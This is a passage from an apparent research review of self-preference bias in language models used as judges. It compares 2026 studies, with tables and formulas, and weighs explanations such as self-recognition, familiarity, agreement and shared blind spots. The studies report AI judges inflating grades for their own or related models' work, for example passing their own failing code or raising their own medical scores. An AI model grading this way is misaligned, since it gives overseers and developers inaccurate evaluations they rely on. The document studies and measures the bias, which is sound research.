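The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those by Panickssery and by Chen, covering 37,448 pairs in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

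The table shows some of the individual results. The third column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Self-preference, in points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
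| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, multiple choice | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Judges varied widely around the average of 89.6%. In mathematics, the average reduction was almost 99%, but seven of the 11 judges had reductions of more than 100%, meaning that they voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'. In the average, they offset judges like Qwen2.5-72B, which still had 20 points of self-preference, though on only 20 problems. Larger models often had more self-preference left. On the multiple-choice questions, it rose steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19.3 for the largest.

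The early claim that AI judges favour their own news summaries did not hold up. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' losing summaries more often than for their own, by 18 to 23 points. This probably doesn't mean they were biased against themselves. The control only ensured that both sets of summaries had lost, so the other models' summaries may have lost more narrowly. The results also depend on GPT-5's preferences, because it decided which summaries had lost.

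The match is closer for questions with a definite answer. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and got consistent results with wider margins of error.

They attribute the votes that don't depend on authorship to uncertainty, because judges seem to guess on questions they can't answer. As evidence, they report that a judge's votes had similar entropy whether or not it had written the wrong answer. Entropy measures how undecided a vote is, and is highest when the probability of voting for an answer is 50%. But entropy is the same at 20% as at 80%, so it can stay similar even when the answer a judge favours changes greatly. Comparing the votes directly gives better evidence because it would show that change.

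Most of these judges are from 2024 or earlier, so the results say little about current models.

### Why a ratio of 20 can mislead

Pombal and colleagues tested newer judges on single criteria instead of whole answers. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure of self-preference is

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

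A value of 1 means the judge treats its own failures the same way it treats others' failures. In the programming part of the study, each criterion was a test that a program had to pass, and the judge read the code to decide whether it passed.

| Judge | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' failed tests passed | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +36.1 |
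| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | +16.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | +13.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | +15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | +19.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku both passed 38% of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio of own failures passed to other models' failures passed is 12 times as high as Claude Haiku's, because GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of other models' failures. Had it passed 3.8%, its ratio would have been 10 instead of 20. Llama Maverick has a larger gap in percentage points than GPT-oss-120B but a much lower ratio, because it passed most failing code from every model. The ratio is unstable when a judge rarely passes other models' failures, so the two percentages are more informative.

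The gap of 36 points for GPT-5 is still the largest in the table. This may be partly because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. GPT-5 solves the easy problems, so most of its failures come from hard ones, while a weak model also fails in obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them, and calculated the ratio separately for each level of difficulty. GPT-5 had failures at five levels, and its ratio was between 7 and 15 at four of them. They also repeated the calculation using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. For three such models, the ratios were 5.5, 7.1 and 12.3.

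At the remaining level, where programs were easiest to grade, GPT-5 caught all of its own failures, about 70. A judge that favoured its own code regardless of quality should have passed some of them. GPT-5 seems to overrate its code mainly when the mistake is hard to see.

Neither control tests GPT-5 on the same bug in another model's program. A program's difficulty for the average judge also differs from its difficulty for GPT-5, which had already overlooked each of these bugs when it wrote the code. A judge can also be lenient with code it didn't write. GPT-oss-120B, from the same company, was even more lenient with GPT-5's failing code (a ratio of 8.95) than with its own, perhaps because the two models miss the same kinds of bug.

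The ratio is also less certain than the published range of 16.6 to 24.6 suggests. That range treats every test as independent, but the benchmark has about 32 tests per problem. GPT-5's 337 failed tests probably come from far fewer faulty programs, and a judge that overlooks one bug may wrongly pass several tests.

Self-preference was much weaker on simple instructions such as "no commas". The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio here too, but it wrongly passed only seven of its own 32 failures.

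### Shifts in medical scores

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check a criterion about tone, so they used the majority vote of five large models as the outside standard. For each judge, they took the difference between its score for a model and the score based on the vote, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models. If a judge scores models 3 points below the vote on average but scores itself 1.6 points above it, the shift in its own favour is 4.6 points.

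GPT-5's shift was that size, on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, raised its own score by 10.9 points. Five of the 12 judges lowered their own scores, by at most 2.1 points.

Shifts of this size can change a ranking. According to the majority vote, GPT-5 scored 71.2 and Gemma 3 4B scored 47.7. When Gemma was the judge, its own score rose by 10.9 points and GPT-5's fell by 12.5, which removed almost all of GPT-5's 23.5-point lead. But Gemma was the least accurate judge in this part of the study, and some of the shift may come from its failure to recognise good medical answers.

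The vote is an imperfect standard because all five voting models were also judges, and each belongs to the same family as at least one other judge in the study. GPT-oss-120B, for instance, may share GPT-5's preferences. When the researchers removed GPT-oss-120B from the vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

### Judging choices instead of writing

Two models rarely write in the same style, so a judge may favour its own answers because of how they are written. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed this possibility by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence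 and two other qualities, without being told which model had made them.

The models had recognisable preferences even when there was no writing style to identify them by. A simple program could match a selection to the right model out of ten 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on average, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so they may just have been good. To separate quality from self-preference, the researchers fitted the equation

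$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection}$$

where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if it didn't. The other terms allow for how generous each judge is, how good each model's selections are, and how good each particular selection is.

Suppose there are only two models, and they give these average scores:

| | A's selections | B's selections |
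|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Judge B | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A and B both rate A's selections a point higher than B's, and A scores both sets half a point higher than B does. The difference in quality and A's generosity fully explain the scores, so $\beta_S$ is zero. If B had given its own selections a 5.5, $\beta_S$ would be 0.5.

With all ten judges, the estimate of $\beta_S$ was +0.18. On each quality, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. Without these two judges, the estimate fell to +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). A judge that gives almost everything a 6 will also give a 6 to its own weak selections, which can raise the estimate even if the judge doesn't favour its own answers.

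Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears under these controls, which is true of the average but not necessarily of each judge. When they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was not significant, but the effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. If the true average is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, about a third of judges score their own answers more than half a point too high or too low. Because the judges differ so much, ten are also too few to rule out an average effect of 0.2 points.

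### The same answer, eight judges

Another way to hold quality equal is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models each answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, with the names removed and the answers in random order.

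The main measure compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the ranks that the other judges give the same answer:

$$D = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges, $r_j$ is the rank from the judge that wrote the answer, and $r_k$ is the rank from outside judge $k$. Suppose there are four judges, and the one that wrote the answer ranks it 2nd while the other three rank it 3rd, 4th and 5th. The outside average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 positions.

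On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than outside judges did, and all eight favoured themselves. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the published win rates and overall rankings. The last column compares scores on a scale from 0 to 5, and a positive number means the judge scored its own answers higher than outside judges did.

| Judge | Own answers' rank, by itself | Own answers' rank, by outsiders | Rank bias | Score bias |
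|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them much higher. This can happen if it gives all answers low scores. For example, it might give its own answer a 3.5 and the others a 2.5, while outside judges give Terra's answer a 4.2. A developer who looked only at the scores would think that Terra underrated its own answers.

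Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answers in 99.4% of the comparisons it judged against competitors, but outsiders also ranked its answers highest overall, at about 2nd on average. Its measured bias of 0.97 positions may be an underestimate, because its answers could rise only about one position.

The bias was smaller in 200 consultations between the models and a simulated patient. It averaged 0.53 to 0.62 positions, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. The bias varied far less across medical specialties, from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, than it did across judges.

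### Would doctors side with the judge or the panel?

This measure captures a judge's disagreement with the other judges, who may be wrong. If doctors ranked the answer in the four-judge example 2nd, the judge that wrote it would have ranked it correctly, but the measure would still give a bias of +2. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' ratings when they published, so nobody can yet say how much each judge overrates its own medical answers.

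Doctors' ratings can't prove all eight judges right, however. The ranks of eight answers always average 4.5, but the judges gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4. Whatever order doctors prefer, the judges placed their own answers about 1.1 positions too high on average. The doctors' ratings could change which models are responsible for the gap, but not the size of the gap.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected people's preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had 12 LLM judges compare the same pairs. They tested whether each judge favoured its own answers, or those of a related model, more than people and unrelated judges did.

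In nine of the 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers by the much older GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. On average, self-preference was strongest for overall quality (5.7 points) and for how natural an answer sounded (5.3), and weakest for safety (1.7).

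The human standard has weaknesses too. Only one person labelled each pair and another reviewed the label, so the study can't show how often two people labelling independently would have disagreed. Ten of the 12 judges also preferred longer answers more often than people did. The comparison with unrelated judges should remove some of the effect of this preference, because many of them share it.

### Why the results differ

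The five 2026 studies hold different things equal:

| Study | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | The judge, the question and the better answer | Who wrote the worse answer | About a tenth of the apparent self-preference remains on average |
| Pombal and colleagues | The judge, and the fact that the work failed | Who wrote the work | Near zero for some judges, 36 points for GPT-5 on code |
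| Chae and colleagues | Generosity and quality, by statistical adjustment | Whether the judge made the selection | About zero on average, with large differences between judges |
| Ansari and colleagues | The answer | Which model judges it | +1.22 positions |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | The pair of answers | Whether a related model, an unrelated model or a person judges it | 5 to 11 points in nine of 12 combinations |

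A judge that writes in bullet points and always prefers them, whoever wrote the answer, would rank its own medical answers higher than outside judges do. It would also favour them more than people do, unless people liked bullet points just as much. It would show no self-preference when judging story selections, because they contain none of its own writing. Similarly, a judge that overlooks a certain kind of bug when both writing and reading code would pass many of its own solutions that failed tests, but this would not affect how it judges stories. The near-zero result found by Chae and colleagues and the 1.22 positions found by Ansari and colleagues can therefore both be correct, even for the same model.

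A high win rate for a judge's own answers is not evidence of bias, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show. Early work found that GPT-4 favours its own news summaries, but a test with a better control did not support that finding. Older models seem to vote for their own wrong answers mostly because they have difficulty judging the question at all.

But some judges, including several recent ones, overrate their own work even after careful controls. The size of the bias varies too much for a single correction to work. If a developer lowered every judge's placement of its own medical answers by the average overrating of 1.22 positions, GPT-5.6 Sol would still place its answers about 1.7 positions higher than outsiders do, while Qwen 3.8 27B would place its own 0.9 positions lower than outsiders do.

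These tests also don't show whether authorship itself causes the preference. In nearly all of them, the judge's own answer differs from the alternatives in style, reasoning or the kind of mistake it contains, and the judge could favour it for any of these differences without recognising it as its own.

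## Why would a model favour an answer it does not know is its own?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers hid which model wrote each answer, so a judge that favoured its own answers must have been responding to something in the text. The four main explanations are that the judge recognises its own writing, prefers wording it finds predictable, agrees with a conclusion it would have reached itself, or overlooks the kinds of mistake that it and related models tend to make.

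### Recognising its own writing

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others when nobody names the author. A model can prefer its own text without this ability, for example if it writes in bullet points and always prefers text that uses them.

Panickssery and colleagues showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from those written by people. The more confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written a summary, the more confident it tended to be that the summary was the better one (a rank correlation of 0.41 on one of the two sets of articles).

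To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to identify their own summaries. The training data contained pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the model's own summary labelled in each pair. Both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. This held even when the researchers trained a model on one newspaper's articles and tested it on another's.

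Fine-tuning might have caused this pattern by itself, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers took as support for their explanation. But the questions about authorship and quality used nearly the same prompt, and the answer to both was "1" or "2". A model trained to choose its own summary for one question may simply do the same for the other. Training on vowel counts could likewise shift both answers together. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't fully establish the cause.

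GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer favoured their own answers when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for answer quality, so the original models show no preference that needs explaining. Recognising their own answers may still affect the fine-tuned versions.

Newer judges provide better evidence for self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each program they graded. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.88 for the judges' own programs when they recognised them and 0.72 when they didn't.

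However, the judges may have guessed the author from their opinion of the code. A judge may attribute a program to another model if it notices a bug, and claim the program as its own if it notices nothing wrong. It would then be claiming the program because it approved of it, rather than the reverse. It's also unclear how common self-recognition is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

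### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

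Suppose the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Their product is 1/16, so the typical (geometric mean) probability is 1/2 and the perplexity is 2. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step. Another wording, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1, has a product of 1/10,000 and a perplexity of 10.

A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity under that model. A judge that gives higher scores to low-perplexity text will therefore favour its own answers without recognising them.

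Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had compared answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. For six other models, the researchers sorted the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Five of the six clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. Once perplexity was taken into account, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference for four of the six.

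These results fit the explanation well, but they come from early chatbots such as Vicuna and Koala. The researchers couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when a judge compares equally familiar texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting the answers into four groups by perplexity for each judge. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programs but only 1.03 for medical answers. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the self-preference for medical answers, but probably not for programs. The groups are broad, though, so a judge's own programs may still have been more familiar to it than the others in the same group.

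Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the explanation, because their judges showed no self-preference on average when grading selections of story ingredients. Each model had recognisable habits of selection, so its own selections should have been familiar to it. But this is a weak test of perplexity, because every selection used sentences from the same list, in shuffled order. A model's own selections may have been barely more predictable to it than any others.

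A harder problem for the familiarity explanation is that some judges disfavour their own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a test of 20 judges on equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. Nearly every model should find its own text familiar, so familiarity alone can't explain why so many judges disfavoured theirs.

### Agreeing with its own answer

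Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, started from the self-recognition explanation but found evidence for a different one. They gave five models multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and each model chose an option and wrote a short reason for it. The models then judged pairs of these answers in both orders. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed.

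Each judge was asked, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the correlation between recognising it and preferring it was .63.

They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms to make it harder to recognise. Both recognition and harmful self-preference fell. Thirty annotators who compared 500 answers before and after the change found no difference in quality. The judges were much less sensitive to the same kind of change in other models' answers.

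The table shows the results for four additional judges. The last two columns are calculated from their published accuracy.

| Judge | Recognised its own answer, before | After | Preferred its own wrong answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.1% |

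Mistral Small almost never identified its own answer, yet it preferred its own wrong answers as often as Kimi and GPT-oss did. Its harmful self-preference also fell the most, although its recognition barely changed. Recognition therefore can't explain much of its self-preference.

The synonyms may have reduced self-preference by making the answer less familiar. Mahbub and Feng chose them because earlier research on detecting AI-written text had found that small changes to a text affect a model's perplexity more when the model wrote it. Self-preference should therefore drop after a change of wording under either explanation.

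Their next experiment had the opposite result. They asked each judge to paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more often, even though the paraphrasing should have made recognition harder and the rival's answer more familiar.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the judges relied on what the answers claimed. A judge that would choose option A can identify the answer defending A as its own, and would also rate that answer as correct. Agreement could therefore produce both recognition and preference, which would explain why the two were correlated. Human annotators checked only the synonyms, so paraphrasing may also have made the rival's reasoning less convincing.

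### Why agreement leads to self-preference

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the four options:

| Option | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 |

The model gives A a probability of 0.50 and B a probability of 0.30, so it answers A. The correct answer is B, which another model chose. If the first model then judges the two answers and its probabilities haven't changed, it will give A a 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30), or 62.5%, chance of being correct. It should vote for A, the best verdict it can give with the information it has.

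This holds whatever the numbers are. If a model answers with its most probable option, no rival option can have a higher probability, so as a judge it will vote for its own answer unless the rival's reasoning changes its assessment. Voting for the most probable option also produces the right verdict when A is correct. Removing this kind of self-preference completely would require a judge to vote for options to which it assigns a lower probability, and it would then make more mistakes on questions it had answered correctly.

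The judge should accept option A from any other model too, so this isn't favouritism towards its own work. Roytburg and colleagues repeated Mahbub and Feng's test with a control that compared each judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models'.

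Style can still matter alongside agreement. To separate the two, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker ones became more likely to stay with their wrong option. The researchers interpret the first result as self-recognition, but the stronger models may also have written more persuasive reasons.

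A smaller experiment with code raises similar doubts about recognition. The researchers had another model restyle the judge's faulty programs without changing their output. When Llama 3.3-70B compared its restyled programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, it chose the correct program 55% of the time, up from 23% before the restyling. It recognised its own programs about 14% of the time in both cases. The percentages suggest that this comparison used only about 22 programs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

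### Shared mistakes and related models

A judge may also favour work by models that resemble it. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked medical answers from other models in their own family higher than outside judges did, by about as much as they overranked their own answers.

Even models from different companies can share blind spots. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that all 12 models' programs had failed, so a verdict of "passed" was always wrong. The five judges they compared missed some of the same bugs, agreeing more often than chance predicts about which failures to pass (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

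Training can pass preferences from one model to another. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the stronger model, acting as a judge, then favours its "student". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models compare the students' answers.

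Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The two judges' average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. Gemini picks its own student in 60% of comparisons, which is also 20% above the two judges' average for that student. The leakage score is the mean of these two 20% figures, so it is also 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the actual score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so neither favoured its own student much over the other's.

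The researchers then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference was nearly as strong for a student's student as for a direct student, and much weaker for models that shared only a developer with the judge. Training on a judge's text, even indirectly, seems to matter more than having the same developer.

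When the judges were asked to identify their students' writing, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, about as well as guessing or worse. A small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so their text did contain recognisable traces. These traces may influence a judge's verdict even though the judge can't use them to identify the author.

Some of the traces are stylistic. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference.

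Family preference and familiarity are hard to separate because a model's text is predictable to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured both in four model families, and no judge graded its own text. They compared the support an answer received from a judge in its own family with the support it received from the other judges. In the table, a win counts as 1, and a tie or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as 0.5.

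| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |

The Yi judge supported its own family's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did, even though it gave them slightly less than half of its support. The gap was the same for Qwen, whose answers are better on average than Yi's. Gemma had the largest gap, 8.4 points, and Llama the smallest, about 3.4.

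The average perplexity of an answer was about 2 for a judge from the same family and about 4 for the others. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. Familiarity may therefore cause much of the preference, but this result doesn't prove it, because similar training could make an answer more predictable and separately make its content more convincing to the judge.

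Not every study finds a family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for answers by three models with human scores, then subtracted the average preference of judges from other families. The remaining preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, which could easily be due to chance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models shared a strong preference for AI-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

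### How these explanations compare with those for people

A model that can't solve a problem will often approve its own wrong solution, just as a student who doesn't know a grammar rule will often miss their own mistakes. Related models also seem to approve each other's mistakes, like two students who learned the same wrong rule.

People and models may also grade by the same preferences that guided their writing. One of the students in Madrid graded her essay mainly on its structure. A student who cares most about structure will probably write a well-structured essay, and then overrate it if her instructor cares more about content. A judge that favours its own style or formatting could overrate its answers in the same way.

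Commitment to an answer explains this preference less well in models than in people. In the experiments that swapped people's answers, many participants defended whichever answer they thought they had given. An AI judge in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer, so it can't defend that answer out of commitment, though it can still reach the same conclusion again.

A judge could favour its own answers for any of these four reasons even if nothing in its training rewarded it for receiving high grades. This doesn't rule out that some models are motivated to flatter themselves, but the results so far can be explained without such a motive.

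### What would separate the explanations

Most of the experiments change several things at once. For example, replacing words with synonyms affects both recognition and familiarity. Better tests would change one thing and keep the rest as constant as possible.

| Explanation | What to change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Train the judge to recognise its own text on one subject, then test it on another | It favours its own answers more, even if they are no more familiar or convincing to it than before |
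| Familiarity | Reword answers to make them more predictable, keeping their meaning and quality the same | It favours the more predictable version, whoever wrote it |
| Shared belief | Show the judge a correct solution that it can follow | It stops preferring its own wrong answers, whatever their style |
| Shared errors and lineage | Compare related and unrelated models' answers with different kinds of mistake | It passes the mistakes it tends to make itself, including those by unrelated models |

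Awuni and colleagues propose the familiarity test as the direct way to find out whether predictability causes the preference. The test would be hard to run because rewording an answer can easily also make it clearer or more persuasive.

Researchers could also combine the tests. They could take a judge's wrong answer, find an unrelated model that gave the same wrong answer for the same reason, and reword both answers until they were equally predictable to the judge. The judge would then compare each one with the same correct answer. If it voted for both wrong answers equally often, neither recognition nor lineage would be needed to explain its votes. If it still favoured its own, shared belief and familiarity could not fully explain the preference.

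## Does marking work as the judge's own change the grade?

Many judges favour their own answers even when nobody names the author, so naming the author might make the favouritism worse. Researchers test this by keeping the work the same and changing only who seems to have written it. They can tell the judge that the work is its own, put a model's name on it, or ask for a grade in the same conversation where the judge produced it. The results seem to conflict.

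### "Your own selection"

Chae and colleagues labeled the selections of story ingredients that their ten models had already graded blind. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly the same when blind. The judge then graded each selection separately, three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

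The table shows the average scores on the seven-point scale.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The researchers separated the effects of the label and the true author with the equation

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{actual}) + \text{judge} + \text{selection}$$

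where "label" is 1 if the prompt calls the selection the judge's own, and "actual" is 1 if it really is. The effect of the label, $\beta_L$, is 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43 points. The effect of the true author, $\beta_A$, is 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02. The last coefficient, $\beta_{LA}$, measures whether the label works better when it is true, and it is −0.01. Only the effect of the label differs significantly from zero.

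The true author had almost no effect partly because the researchers had picked pairs that the judge rated equally when it graded them blind. The label effect doesn't depend on the pairing, since every selection received both labels.

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but not in the same way. The table compares each judge's labelled scores with its earlier blind scores for the same selections. The last column is the difference between the other two.

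| Judge | Change when labelled its own | Change when labelled another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
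| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Claude and DeepSeek raised scores for work labelled as their own and hardly changed the rest. GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. On average, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the other label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from marking down work attributed to another model. This split is less certain than the gap itself because the sentence with the "own" label also described the ingredients as the most useful ones for writing a story, which the blind prompt did not.

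The phrase "another language model" also attributes the selection to an AI. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that both people and LLM judges trust the same text more when it is labeled as written by a person rather than an AI. Distrust of AI can't easily explain the whole gap, because "your own selection" also implies an AI author. A third label naming a person would help separate a preference for the judge's own work from a general distrust of AI.

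Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a standard style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label had these effects:

| Quality | Effect of the "own" label |
|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Overall | +0.20 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

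The judges rated a proposal as more original but less feasible when they thought it was their own. This suggests the label didn't simply make them more generous, which should have raised the feasibility scores too. Perhaps they assume that more original proposals are harder to carry out.

### Names and reputations

A label can also be a model's name, such as "Claude". The name may carry a reputation, and the judge may not know that the name is its own.

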